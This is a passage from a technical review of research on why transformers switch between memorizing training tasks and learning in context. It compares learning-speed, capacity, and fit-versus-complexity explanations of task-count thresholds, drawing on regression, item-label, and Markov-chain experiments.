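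The account also leaves out the smaller terms in the free energy, which include the influence of the prior and the total volume of each region. Carroll and colleagues assume that these cancel. If the published losses are taken at face value, the two main terms alone would put the toy network's switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 samples instead of 600. The smaller terms matter less as *n* grows, but they could still affect which solution a network finds early in training. The main terms also cannot explain grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and later finds a simpler general solution with the same loss. Carroll and colleagues note that the smaller terms would have to explain it.

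The LLC also depends on a network's particular weights, not only on the predictor it implements. Carroll and colleagues could therefore measure the LLC of memorizing or of ridge regression only in networks that had ended up with that solution. Above the threshold, no network memorized, so they could not measure the LLC needed to tell whether memorizing had become too complex. The ridge solution that a network passes through early in training also may not have the same LLC as the one that other networks settle into at the end.

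The account therefore predicts an order of events, and that the loss gap shrinks while the LLC gap grows, but it doesn't predict the number of tasks at which the threshold falls. Cagnetta and Christensen call both this account and the hierarchical model phenomenological for this reason. The singular learning theory account also compares only finished solutions, so two solutions with the same loss and LLC have the same free energy to leading order, even if gradient descent takes a thousand steps to find one and a million to find the other.

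## Learning speed as the cause of the threshold

If gradient descent takes far longer to find one solution than another, the threshold may just reflect which one the network learns first. Nguyen and Reddy (ICLR 2025) argued that this explains the threshold they measured at about 10,000 item-label pairs.

### A task that both solutions solve perfectly

Each item in the task is a vector of 63 random numbers with one of two labels, assigned at random. The training set contains *T* item-label pairs. Each sequence shows the network 100 of these pairs, then repeats one of the 100 items without its label, which the network has to supply. It can recall the label from its weights or find the earlier copy of the item in the context and read the label there.

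Two tests distinguish copying from recall, because only copying works on new items and only recall works on training items that have no copy in the context. Nguyen and Reddy used a network with one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP. One attention layer is enough for copying because each input vector holds an item together with its label. Networks trained on well under 10,000 item-label pairs recalled labels and never learned to copy. Networks trained on well over 10,000 pairs copied reliably but could not recall. Their copying accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then jumped to nearly 100%.

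Copying is always right in this task, so memorizing fits the data no better. The hierarchical Bayesian model should therefore favour copying at almost any task count, because no evidence for memorizing can accumulate and a table of thousands of items is much longer than a rule for copying. Yet the networks memorized sets of several thousand pairs. Wurgaft and colleagues applied their model to a version of the task with noisy items, where memorizing does fit better.

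### Two parts that add their outputs

To explain the switch, Nguyen and Reddy built a minimal model with two parts. The MLP receives only the unlabelled item and produces a score for its label. The attention part receives the context and produces a second score, and the model adds the two. Nguyen and Reddy assumed that the parts work independently, rather than deriving the model from the transformer, and then tested the consequences in the full network.

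Two numbers describe the attention part. The first is its sharpness *a*, which determines how strongly it favours items similar to the unlabelled one. For a context of *C* pairs, the matching item receives a share of the attention equal to

e^*a* / (e^*a* + *C* − 1).

With 100 pairs, the share is 1% at *a* = 0 and one half at *a* = 4.6. The second number is the readout strength *r*, which determines how much the retrieved label affects the score. Copying requires both to be large, and both start near zero. Early in training, gradient descent changes them at the rates

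d*r*/d*t* = (*q* / *C*) · (e^*a* − *k* · *r*)

d*a*/d*t* = (*q* / *C*) · *r* · e^*a*.

Here *q* is the probability that the MLP assigns to the wrong label, averaged over the training items. It starts at ½, when the MLP is guessing, and falls towards zero as the MLP memorizes. The quantity *k* also depends on the MLP and rises from ½ towards 1.

Progress is slow at first because the matching item gets only about 1/*C* of the attention, so copying barely affects the loss. As *a* grows, the factor e^*a* in both equations speeds up learning, which produces the long plateau and the sudden jump.

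Memorizing interferes with copying through the factor *q*. Gradient descent learns from errors, and once the MLP labels the training items correctly, few errors remain for the attention part to learn from. At this stage the MLP still memorizes as fast as it would alone, because the attention part's output is too small to affect it.

The first equation also contains a less obvious push towards copying. At *a* = 0, the term e^*a* equals 1, so *r* starts to grow before attention can pick out the matching item. This happens because the labels in a context are rarely split evenly. If 55 of the 100 labels are positive, an item drawn from that context has a 55% chance of being positive, so averaging the labels helps a little in predicting the item's label.

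To test this, Nguyen and Reddy gave every context exactly 50 labels of each kind. In the minimal model, *r* and *a* can then drift towards a useless solution instead of growing. Far fewer of the transformers learned to copy, and the threshold rose greatly. Balancing the labels changes neither the size of the table nor the accuracy of copying, so a trade-off between fit and complexity does not explain this shift.

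### Why identical networks end up differently

The two equations also give the time at which copying appears. While *r* is small, the term *k* · *r* is negligible. Dividing the first equation by the second then gives d*r*/d*a* = 1/*r*, so *r*² = 2(*a* − *a*₀) if *r* starts at zero and *a* starts at *a*₀. Substituting this into the second equation and integrating until *a* becomes very large gives

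2 ∫ *q* d*t* = √(2π) · *C* · e^(−*a*₀).

The left side is the error the MLP has left uncorrected, summed since the start of training. The right side is the total the attention part needs to form the copying circuit.

If the MLP learns nothing, *q* stays at ½ and the left side equals the elapsed time. With 100 pairs and *a*₀ = 0, copying appears after about 251 units of time, each equal to some fixed number of training steps. Starting at *a*₀ = 0.5 shortens this to 152 units, and starting at −0.5 lengthens it to 413. Because this time depends exponentially on *a*₀, ordinary random variation in the initial weights should make a few runs learn to copy very late.

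Nguyen and Reddy checked this by training about 100 transformers at each context length, with a new set of items at every step so that memorizing was impossible. The median time to learn copying grew in proportion to the context length, as the formula predicts, and the times had a long upper tail. They found the same pattern in two-layer transformers.

With a fixed training set, the MLP eventually memorizes the labels, leaving no errors to learn from. Let *M*(*T*) be 2 ∫ *q* d*t* over unlimited training, which is roughly the time the MLP takes to memorize *T* pairs. Copying forms only if *M*(*T*) exceeds the total the attention part needs. In the following example, with invented numbers, *q* decays exponentially and *M*(*T*) is 260.

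| Initial sharpness *a*₀ | Total error needed | Time at which copying forms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 152 | 229 |
| 0.1 | 227 | 535 |
| 0 | 251 | 865 |
| −0.1 | 277 | Never |

In this example, a network learns to copy after time 865 only if *a*₀ lies between about −0.04 and 0. Most networks therefore either learn fairly early or never learn, the same split found among transformers trained near the threshold.

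### The memorization scaling law

Predicting how the threshold moves requires knowing how *M*(*T*) grows with the number of pairs. No existing theory predicts this, so Nguyen and Reddy measured it by training standalone MLPs to memorize between 500 and 50,000 pairs. *M*(*T*) grew in proportion to *T*^0.7, so memorizing twice as many pairs takes about 1.6 times as long.

At the threshold *T**, the memorizing time equals the total error that copying needs, so

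(*T**)^0.7 ∝ *C* · e^(−*a*₀), and therefore *T** ∝ *C*^(1/0.7) = *C*^1.43 for a given *a*₀.

They then trained full transformers at several context lengths and measured an exponent of 1.41, so doubling the context length raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7.

This agreement is the strongest evidence for the account. The exponent of 0.7 comes from networks with no attention and no context, yet it correctly predicts how context length affects a different network. Program length cannot explain the result, because neither the table nor the copying rule gets longer when the context does.

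The theory predicts only the exponent, though. The threshold's value depends on the number of steps per unit of time, which the theory doesn't specify. The derivation also assumes that different items have no similarity. Random vectors of 63 numbers have some, and Nguyen and Reddy expect the theory to fail when contexts become long enough.

*M*(*T*) also distinguishes a threshold set by learning speed from one set by capacity. If the MLP cannot store all the pairs, *q* never falls to zero, the errors add up without limit, and copying eventually forms. The threshold would then lie where the number of pairs exceeds the MLP's capacity. If *M*(*T*) is finite, the network could have memorized every pair and generalizes only because copying formed first.

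The measured *M*(*T*) appeared finite up to 50,000 pairs, five times the threshold, so capacity does not set the threshold in this network. That finding relies on extrapolating from runs of limited length, but the MLPs did memorize sets of up to 10,000 pairs almost perfectly. Gibson and colleagues later tested the idea more directly by changing the speeds of competing circuits.

Nguyen and Reddy do not rule out capacity limits in other networks. The data can have the same effect as a lack of capacity if a few items are very common and most are very rare, because the network keeps making errors on the rare ones for so long that its total error over time can be infinite. This fits the 2022 observation that skewed data encourages in-context learning.

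### Transience through uneven regularization

After copying has formed, the competition reverses, and copying slows memorization. The loss is now approximately *c* · e^(−*r*), where *c* starts near 1 and falls as the MLP memorizes. The factor e^(−*r*) also scales down the errors that reach the MLP. At *r* = 5 this factor is about 1/150, so memorization nearly stops.

It does not stop completely, but without a penalty on large weights, *r* keeps creeping upwards and copying never fades. Adding a penalty of (λ/2) · *r*² pulls *r* down until it settles where

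*r* · e^*r* = *c* / λ.

With λ = 0.001, *r* is about 5.2 when *c* is 1, 3.4 when *c* is 0.1, and 0.6 when *c* is 0.001. Copying therefore disappears once the MLP has memorized well enough to bring *c* down to about λ.

In the transformers, copying faded when Nguyen and Reddy penalized the attention weights more heavily than the MLP's. A heavier penalty on attention made copying fade sooner, and a very heavy one kept it from forming. The losses on the two tests were also related as the minimal model predicts. While copying dominates, the loss on new items is about e^(−*r*). In the recall test, attention retrieves an unrelated label. That label is wrong half the time, and the loss is then about *r*, so the average loss is about *r*/2. A loss of 0.01 on new items should go with a recall loss of about 2.3, and the measured losses closely followed the predicted curve.

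In the 2023 image experiments, a penalty on large weights had the opposite effect and preserved in-context learning. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that a single penalty on the whole network affects several circuits at once, in ways that are hard to separate. For example, it could slow memorizing as well as weaken copying.

Their mechanism cannot explain transience in regression, where Carroll and colleagues observed it without weight decay. Memorizing has the lower loss there, which is enough to favor it. When copying is already perfect, memorizing cannot lower the loss, so something else must favor it.

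### A gate between two predictors

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) attributes the fading of in-context learning to the number of examples of each class a network has seen. (This is a different group from Chan and colleagues, 2022.) The paper's model also has two predictors. One is a table with a separate entry for each possible query, and the other combines the labels in the context. For each input, a gate sets how much the model relies on each predictor.

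The table improves with data. After *N* examples of a query, its expected log loss is within about

((*L* − 1) / 2) · (ln *N*) / *N*

nats of the best possible value, where *L* is the number of classes. With ten classes, that is 0.21 nats after 100 examples and 0.03 after 1,000. The in-context predictor has a minimum error that more data cannot remove, because it never completely ignores irrelevant labels in the context. If the true labels contain little noise, the table eventually becomes the better predictor.

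To show that training can find the right setting of the gate, Chan and colleagues use regret, the total loss of a learner during training minus the total loss of the best fixed predictor chosen in hindsight. They prove that

loss of the combined model ≤ loss of the best table + regret of the gate + regret of the table.

For standard gradient methods, both regrets grow as the square root of the number of examples, so the average regret per example shrinks towards zero. The combined model therefore ends up at least about as good as the best table. As in prequential coding, the learner predicts each example before training on it, so the training loss also measures performance on new data.

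This account predicts that in-context learning fades one class at a time, starting with the common ones. Chan and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on ten classes, five of which made up 90% of the data. In-context learning disappeared sooner for the common classes, and for a while the networks recalled the labels of common classes but copied those of rare classes from the context. With 95 rare classes instead of five, in-context learning lasted longer but still faded. When the items were noisy enough to make recall unreliable, in-context learning did not fade within the range of data tested.

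They also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, to memorize where eight people live. Before fine-tuning, when a prompt placed one of them in a different city, the model always answered with the city in the prompt. Afterwards it sometimes gave the memorized city instead.

Chan and colleagues' theory is better at explaining why in-context learning fades than at predicting whether it appears. It leaves out the time needed to learn the in-context predictor, which is one of the two learning times that Nguyen and Reddy compare. It also assumes that each predictor learns from its own losses, so memorizing a table doesn't reduce the errors from which the in-context predictor learns. Under this theory, memorizing too quickly could not prevent a network from learning to copy, although it does in Nguyen and Reddy's experiments.

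### Strategies that compete and help each other

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that the two solutions can share components, whereas both theories treat them as separate parts. The researchers trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each sequence contained two labelled images and a third, unlabelled image from the same class as one of them.

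The networks first learned to copy and later switched to a strategy the researchers had not expected. The final networks used their memory to choose between the two labels in the context, rather than recalling a label from the weights alone. They chose the correct label even when it appeared next to the wrong image, but they almost always failed when it was missing from the context.

The switch took place in the first layer. During the copying phase, attention heads there linked each label to the image before it. Later they attended to the label itself. The second layer, which retrieves a label and passes it to the output, hardly changed. When Singh and colleagues inserted the second layer from the end of training into networks from earlier in training, those networks behaved almost as before, except for those from the very start.

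Sharing this layer helps copying emerge. On data that only copying could solve, networks trained from scratch got stuck for a long time, while those given a finished second layer from an ordinary run learned quickly. A second layer from a network that had never learned to copy also worked, but only if it came from the middle of training, after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences. Before that it was too undeveloped, and afterwards it had probably become too specialized.

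The strategies still compete for the first layer. If a network had fully developed the memory-based strategy before the researchers switched it to ordinary data, it never learned to copy. If it had only begun to develop that strategy, it learned to copy for a while and then stopped. Copying did not emerge with only 1,600 classes and five images of each. Singh and colleagues suspect that the memory-based strategy forms too quickly when there are few classes. Nguyen and Reddy explain the threshold the same way, although in Singh and colleagues' account one strategy also speeds up the other.

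Singh and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a toy model in which two mechanisms share some components and compete over the rest. One learns faster, while the other reaches a lower final loss. When they removed the difference in final loss, the faster mechanism won permanently. Based on this result, they changed the real task by making one labelled image identical to the unlabelled one, so that copying no longer required matching two different drawings of a character. Copying then persisted to the end of training in the small networks and in 12-layer transformers.

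That result agrees with the minimal model, where copying also relies on exact matches and persists unless a weight penalty weakens it. The assumption of independent parts looks less general. It is reasonable for a network that can memorize in its MLP and copy with its attention layer, but fails when both strategies use the same heads.

### Do complex solutions simply take longer to learn?

Wurgaft and colleagues, who include Reddy, say that the trade-off between loss and complexity in their model explains why two solutions compete. In their view, Nguyen and Reddy assume this competition and then analyse its dynamics. Wurgaft and colleagues also point out that transience occurs in the urn problem, where their one-layer networks never form induction heads, so an explanation tied to that circuit cannot be general. They concede that their model does not describe how gradient descent carries out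 the trade-off.

Learning speed could be the missing mechanism behind the threshold. If each stored task takes time to learn, a longer table takes longer to memorize, and that delay can look like a preference for simplicity. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) provide evidence for such a link from small transformers trained on division modulo a prime. They measured how long each network took to generalize and how long it took to memorize random labels containing the same amount of information.

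Memorizing time depended almost entirely on the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. According to the fitted curve, a network needs about 37 passes through the data to memorize it if the labels fill 10% of its capacity, 111 passes at 20% and over 1,000 at 40%. Networks with ample room to memorize still generalized immediately if generalizing was faster. The size at which networks consistently memorized first was correlated with, but not equal to, the size at which memorizing and generalizing took equally long.

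Capacity affects how fast a network learns, so it can affect the outcome long before it runs out. This may be why wider MLPs memorized at higher task counts in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments. The same table takes up a smaller share of a wider network's capacity, so the wider network should learn it sooner.

*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) also found that a short random target can take longer to learn than a longer one generated by a rule. This is expected if learning time increases with the length of the target's shortest description rather than the length of the target itself.

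But description length cannot be the only influence on learning time. The copying rule is equally short at every context length, yet the time to learn it grows in proportion to context length. That time also depends exponentially on the initial weights, and balancing the labels can prevent learning altogether.

The time needed to memorize a table of a given size also varies. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained networks on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, some much more common than others. The networks needed fewer repetitions to memorize the rarer sequences, which they mostly learned later in training. The researchers infer that the rate of memorizing rises as a power of training time, with an exponent between 2 and 6.

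Nguyen and Reddy's scaling law may reflect a similar effect. If the time needed to memorize the pairs grows as *T*^0.7, the number of repetitions per pair falls by about 19% each time the number of pairs doubles.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute part of the acceleration to attention heads that learn to pass on information identifying the sequence, which the MLP uses to store it. Memorization in these networks therefore depends partly on attention. When they replaced all the sequences after 40,000 steps, accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had first risen. The new set was as large and as random as the old one, so its description was no shorter, yet the largest one-layer network memorized some of the new sequences after seeing them once.

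## Two thresholds in one network

Slow learning and limited capacity can each keep a network from memorizing, and they may set separate thresholds in the same network. The evidence comes from transformers trained on Markov chains, where each task is one chain, defined by a table of the probabilities of moving between states. With ten states, the table has ten rows of ten probabilities, and each row must add up to 1. That leaves 90 free numbers per chain, compared with eight for a regression vector in the 2023 experiment.

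### Four strategies

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sets of 4 to 2,048 chains. Each training sequence was a new run of 512 states from one chain in the set. At most points in training, the networks' predictions resembled one of four strategies.

| Strategy | How it predicts the next state |
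|---|---|
| Single-state generalizing | Counts how often each state has occurred in the context |
| Pair generalizing | Counts which states have followed the current state in the context |
| Single-state memorizing | Finds the stored chains that fit the state counts and uses their transition probabilities |
| Pair memorizing | Finds the stored chains that fit the observed transitions and uses their transition probabilities |

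After the sequence A B A B A, single-state generalizing favours A, the more common state, while pair generalizing favours B, which has followed A both times. Pair generalizing works best on new chains, and pair memorizing works best on the training chains.

Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the strategies apart. The first shuffled the context, which destroys the transitions but keeps the counts, so it harms only the pair strategies. The second used sequences from chains outside the training set. If a network memorizes, its predictions on these sequences are closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains.

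### Linear Interpolation of Algorithms

Networks often change strategy gradually, so Park and colleagues also measured how much each strategy contributes to the output. Their method, Linear Interpolation of Algorithms, approximates the network's prediction as a weighted average:

network's prediction ≈ *w*₁ · *P*₁ + *w*₂ · *P*₂ + *w*₃ · *P*₃ + *w*₄ · *P*₄.

*P*₁ to *P*₄ are the predictions of the four strategies. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. For each task count and each saved point in training, they are the weights that minimize the squared difference between the two sides on sequences from the training chains.

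The fit was close, with a squared error of around 0.001 in most conditions and about 0.005 where one strategy was replacing another. When Park and colleagues added four arbitrary predictors to the mixture, the fit gave these predictors almost no weight.

The weights explain why performance on new chains can improve and then get worse while the training loss keeps falling. With 64 chains, the network began with single-state generalizing and switched to pair generalizing after several hundred steps, which sharply reduced its error on new chains. After about 1,000 steps, pair memorizing slowly took over because it fits the training chains better, and the error on new chains rose again. Park and colleagues reproduced this fall and rise in error using only weights fitted to the training chains.

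The mixture did not reproduce the network's behavior exactly, as it predicted slightly larger errors on new chains than the network made. Park and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on memorizing when a sequence comes from a training chain. If so, a mixture with a single set of weights cannot describe the network on both kinds of sequence. The hierarchical Bayesian model has the same limitation.

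Performance on new chains can also get worse as the context grows. In a network trained on 16 chains, the error first rose with context length and then fell. Given an unfamiliar chain, a memorizing predictor puts more weight on the most similar stored chain as the context gets longer. But with this many free parameters per chain, even the most similar stored chain is usually a worse match than the average of all of them.

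### Why the weights do not predict a threshold

Linear Interpolation of Algorithms needs a trained network to produce weights. It can show that pair generalizing first becomes important at around 64 chains, but not why this happens there instead of at 640. Park, Lubana and Hidenori Tanaka later worked with Wurgaft on the hierarchical Bayesian model, which replaces the separately fitted weights with a formula.

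Park and colleagues did record how the threshold moves when the network or the data changes.

| Change from the standard set-up | Chains needed for pair generalizing to appear |
|---|---|
| None | 2^6 |
| MLP hidden layers one-sixteenth as wide | 2^5 |
| MLP hidden layers four times as wide | More than 2^6 |
| Learned position labels instead of a fixed encoding | 2^8 |
| Whole network four times as wide | 2^10 |
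| Two states instead of ten | Almost never appears, even at 2^11 |

Using one attention head or sixteen made little difference. Park and colleagues see no obvious reason why a wider network could not also learn to generalize, so they infer that wider networks learn the memorizing strategies sooner.

The effect of width depends on how one compares the networks. The table's figures come from runs with equal total computation, in which wider networks train for fewer steps. When every network trained for 10,000 steps, the larger ones generalized to new chains. Park and colleagues attribute this reversal to larger networks learning more per step.

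The two-state result is also less informative than it looks. A two-state chain has only two free parameters, and a context of 512 states determines each to within about 0.03. If 2,048 chains are spread over all possible pairs of values, neighbouring chains are only about 0.02 apart, so memorizing and generalizing give almost the same predictions.

Park and colleagues did not settle what happens to pair generalizing below 64 chains. It appeared after about the same number of steps at task counts that differed by a factor of 32, so it might also develop below 64 chains if memorizing did not develop first. Alternatively, the circuit might form there without affecting the output. They proposed testing this by disabling the memorizing strategy, but did not know how.

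### The two circuits

Gibson and colleagues came closer to such a test by tracing the circuits behind the strategies and changing how fast those circuits form. Gautam Reddy, one of Gibson's colleagues on the study, had also developed the kinetic theory with Nguyen. The transformer in Gibson's study had two layers, represented each state with 64 numbers and trained on sequences of up to 256 states.

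Pair generalizing uses an induction head. In the first layer, each position attends to the state just before it and stores a copy. In the second layer, the current position attends to positions whose stored copy matches the current state, and averages the states at those positions. If the current state is 3, and earlier 3s were followed by 7, 7 and 1, the circuit predicts 7 with a probability of about two thirds.

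Pair memorizing uses what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head, which works in three stages:

1. The first layer's attention and MLP encode each pair of neighbouring states as a vector.
2. The second layer's attention averages these vectors over the sequence. The result, called the task vector, indicates which chain produced the sequence.
3. The second layer's MLP decodes the task vector, together with the current state, into probabilities for the next state.

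The encoding has to be nonlinear. If it added a vector for the first state to a vector for the second, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs and would contain no information about transitions.

To test this account, Gibson and colleagues took a sequence from one chain and replaced its task vector with one from another chain. The network then predicted the next state using the second chain's transition probabilities. Further tests suggested that the task vector encodes which chain produced the sequence rather than a summary of the observed transitions.

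### The first threshold

All the networks began with single-state generalizing. With few chains, they moved to single-state memorizing and then gradually to pair memorizing. With more chains, they formed an induction head instead. The threshold between these outcomes was about 94 chains, close to the 64 in Park and colleagues' experiments, which tested only powers of two.

Near the line, the outcome depended on chance. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the random starting weights. Some networks formed an induction head early, and the others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. The hierarchical Bayesian model would predict the same result for all 64, because its posterior odds depend only on the task count and training length.

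Gibson and colleagues attribute the threshold to a race between memorizing the chains and forming an induction head. More chains take longer to memorize, but the induction head takes about the same time to form at any task count above the threshold. Their mathematical analysis of a simplified transformer suggests that this is because the induction head starts to form from two weak regularities that are present even with an unlimited supply of chains.

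One regularity is that a random chain returns to the state it was in two steps earlier slightly more often than chance. With ten states, the average probability is 10.8% instead of 10%, because some states tend to repeat. This slightly favors a first layer that attends to the previous state, and the other regularity slightly favors a second layer that matches states. Together they move the network slowly away from single-state generalizing until the circuit suddenly forms.

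The analysis also predicts how the formation time grows with sequence length. This prediction held for networks with simple position labels trained by plain gradient descent, but failed with the position encoding used in the main experiments, so it cannot be used to calculate the first threshold from the sequence length.

#### How an early lead becomes permanent

Gibson and colleagues explain the sharp split between networks by treating the output as a mixture of two circuits:

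prediction = *g* · A + (1 − *g*) · B.

Circuits A and B each assign a probability to the next state, and *g* is a gate between 0 and 1. Gradient descent raises *g* whenever A gives the actual next state a higher probability than B does. The gate also scales each circuit's training signal, by *g* for A and by 1 − *g* for B. If A has a small early lead and *g* rises to 0.9, A's training signal is nine times as strong as B's, other things being equal.

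If the gate adjusts faster than the circuits develop, the circuit that is ahead early can suppress the other, even if the other would eventually have predicted better. The gate plays much the same role as the shrinking error in Nguyen and Reddy's equations. This picture is simplified, since a transformer has no separate component that acts as the gate, and the argument does not give the value of 94.

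#### Changing the speed of each circuit

The first threshold could also arise without a race, if the network uses whichever of the two solutions fits better. As chains are added, it becomes harder to identify a chain from its state counts alone, so single-state memorizing gets worse. At some task count, its loss rises above that of pair generalizing.

To separate these explanations, Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head by cutting the learning signal for attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal strength. This changed neither the network's predictions nor what it could compute. They also trained for ten times as many steps to allow for the slower learning. The threshold roughly doubled. The intervention does not change the loss or complexity of any strategy, so neither can account for the shift.

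It makes sense that the threshold moved by less than a factor of ten, because the induction head also depends on matching in the second layer, which still learned at its usual speed. In Gibson and colleagues' analysis, the matching step largely determines when the circuit forms.

Their other intervention sped up memorizing. They gave each chain its own learned vector and added it to the input of the second layer's MLP, so the network no longer had to infer which chain a sequence came from. This raised the threshold about tenfold. In control runs with few chains, it made memorizing faster, and in control runs with many chains, it did not change when the induction head formed.

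This result is weaker evidence for a race, despite the larger effect. Supplying the chain's identity speeds up memorizing, but it also simplifies the memorizing circuit and makes it more accurate, because the network no longer makes errors in identifying the chain. A theory based on fit and complexity would therefore also predict a higher threshold. The main evidence for a race is the slowed induction head, which Gibson and colleagues tested in four networks.

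Their experiments partly answer Park and colleagues' question. Pair generalizing does not appear below the threshold when memorizing has its usual head start, and changing the head start moves the threshold. Nobody has shown that an induction head would form with, say, 30 chains if memorizing were impossible.

### The second threshold

Above 94 chains, the induction head forms first, but the network may still switch to pair memorizing later. Above a second threshold, this switch never happens. Gibson and colleagues could not observe that threshold directly, because the training loss keeps falling slowly and a network that has not yet memorized might still do so.

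Instead, they measured the delay between the formation of the induction head and the point at which the training loss falls below that of the ideal pair generalizing predictor. A network can get below that loss only by memorizing something about its training chains. The delay grew with the task count *T*, and they fitted it with a curve that becomes infinite at a task count *T*₂:

delay ∝ 1 / (*T*₂ − *T*)^γ, with *T*₂ ≈ 7,000 and γ ≈ 2.

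With an exponent of 2, halving the distance to the threshold quadruples this part of the delay. Compared with its length at 3,500 chains, it is four times as long at 5,250 and sixteen times as long at 6,125. The fit also includes a linear offset and uses the median of four networks at each task count.

The curve's infinite value is an assumption of the formula. A delay that grew very steeply but stayed finite could look similar over the range of task counts that researchers can feasibly test. In that case, networks trained on more than 7,000 chains would also memorize eventually, which is the central point in the dispute over whether thresholds are permanent.

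#### Counting memorized chains

Gibson and colleagues made a separate estimate by checking which chains a network had memorized. They counted a chain as memorized if the network's loss on it was at least 0.001 nats lower than the ideal pair generalizing predictor's. They chose this margin because networks trained on an unlimited supply of chains, and therefore unable to memorize any, varied by about that much from chain to chain.

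The share of memorized chains followed an S-shaped curve during training, which Gibson and colleagues extended to estimate the final share. Beyond about 256 chains, the final share fell linearly with the number of chains, and would reach zero at around 5,000 if the line continued. They consider this consistent with the first estimate of 7,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the second estimate depends on two extrapolations, first in training time and then in the number of chains. Changing the 0.001 margin also changes the slope of the line.

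If a network had room for a fixed number of chains, it could memorize that many and use the induction head for the rest. The share of chains it memorized would then fall in inverse proportion to the task count and never reach zero. A share of zero would instead mean that adding chains eventually makes every one too hard to store or recognize.

#### Fit and storage at 7,000 chains

Memorizing still has a large fit advantage at the second threshold. Over 256 states, the pair generalizing predictor loses roughly 50 nats because it must estimate the transition probabilities from the context. An ideal memorizing predictor loses at most ln 7,000, or about 9 nats, in identifying the chain. Memorizing would therefore reduce the loss by around 40 nats per sequence.

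A simple trade-off between fit and description length does not explain the threshold either. At ten bits per number, a table of 7,000 chains takes up 6.3 million bits. An ideal compressor saving 40 nats (58 bits) per sequence would save that many bits after about 110,000 sequences. These networks train on that many sequences in fewer than 900 steps, and Gibson and colleagues' main runs lasted a million steps.

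Storage is a more plausible limit. The transformer has about 91,000 weights, while 7,000 chains contain 630,000 free numbers. Song and Ye estimated that their small transformers could store about 0.785 bits per weight. If the same figure applied here, the network could hold around 72,000 bits, or about ten bits for each of 7,000 chains. With 256 chains, roughly where networks stopped memorizing every chain, it would have 280 bits per chain, or about three bits per free number. The comparison is crude because Song and Ye measured storage of random labels in a different task.

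### A minimal model of the memorizing circuit

To find out which part of the network imposes the limit, Gibson and colleagues built a model with only the task recognition head. An MLP encodes each pair of neighbouring states, the model averages the results into a task vector, and a second MLP decodes that vector together with the current state. The model has no second attention layer to match states, so it cannot form an induction head.

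They increased the number of chains until the model's training loss was no better than that of the ideal pair generalizing predictor, then repeated this with different versions of the model. Giving the encoder a second hidden layer hardly changed this limit. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers lowered it by about a factor of ten, from thousands of chains to hundreds or fewer.

For task vectors with fewer than 100 components, the limit also grew roughly exponentially with the number of components. One would expect this if each component helps to tell chains apart. For example, with two distinguishable values per component, ten components could label 1,024 chains and eleven could label 2,048.

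Gibson and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a task vector into the right transition probabilities, rather than identifying the chain. The experiment supports this for the minimal model, but the result is hard to apply to the transformer. The transformer's decoder has only one hidden layer, and the minimal model with a decoder of that depth reached its limit at around 100 chains, far below 7,000. The transformer's second MLP also receives information that the first has processed, which may make up some of the difference.

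The other difficulty is that each run of the minimal model lasted 400,000 steps. A decoder that needed more training would have looked the same as one that lacked the capacity. The search therefore measures what the model can learn in that many steps, which is only indirect evidence of what it can represent.

With many chains and a task vector of about 100 components, the minimal model unexpectedly performed as well as the ideal pair generalizing predictor on new chains. A vector of that size can hold all 100 transition probabilities, so the decoder can read them off directly. With few chains, the model memorized even when its task vector was large enough for it to generalize.

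Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer of the full transformer to average evenly, which prevents an induction head from forming. All four strategies appeared again once the network was wide enough. A network can therefore switch from memorizing to generalizing as tasks are added without separate circuits for the two. The race between circuits explains the first threshold in the standard transformer, but thresholds do not generally require such a race.

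### Can speed and capacity both be right?

Gibson and colleagues argue that their two thresholds reconcile the competing explanations. Speed determines whether the network generalizes at all, and capacity determines whether it keeps generalizing. Researchers who measured different thresholds could therefore have reached different conclusions without contradicting each other.

Carroll and colleagues found the same sequence in regression as they added tasks, but learning speed may not set the lower boundary there. They estimated that with very few tasks, memorizing is both simpler and more accurate than generalizing, so a network would gain no simplicity or accuracy by generalizing first. Nobody has slowed the learning of one solution in regression to see whether the boundary moves.

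Speed and capacity are also hard to separate, since a network memorizes more slowly as the data fills more of its capacity. Nguyen and colleagues found that transformers with more parameters can store more random sequences and memorize them faster. When Park and colleagues made their network four times as wide, they changed both properties at once, so either could have caused the sixteenfold rise in the threshold.

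The same overlap affects the second threshold. Memorizing should slow down sharply as the number of chains approaches the network's capacity, so a long delay is evidence of a capacity limit only if the delay becomes infinite. Song and Ye fitted an exponential curve to their memorizing times, and this curve stays finite, reaching about 800,000 passes through the data at full capacity. They measured times only up to about half of capacity, so the curve is weak evidence about what happens at the limit, where the predicted delay depends heavily on the choice of formula.

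The evidence is therefore stronger for the explanation of the first threshold than for that of the second. Gibson and colleagues moved the first threshold by changing learning speed alone. For the second, they have two extrapolations and a minimal model, and they describe the capacity limit only as likely. A comparable test would change the full transformer's decoder and check whether the estimate of 7,000 moves as the minimal model predicts.

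They did vary the architecture and the data in other ways. The four strategies appeared in every version except a one-layer transformer, which has too few layers for either pair strategy. These runs lasted at most 100,000 steps and tested whether the strategies appear, not where the second threshold lies.

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) provide a partial check with deeper networks. They trained six-layer transformers on Markov chains with six states. Three common chains supplied 90% of the sequences, and a varying number of rare chains shared the remaining 10%. With more rare chains, the networks switched from memorizing to generalizing.

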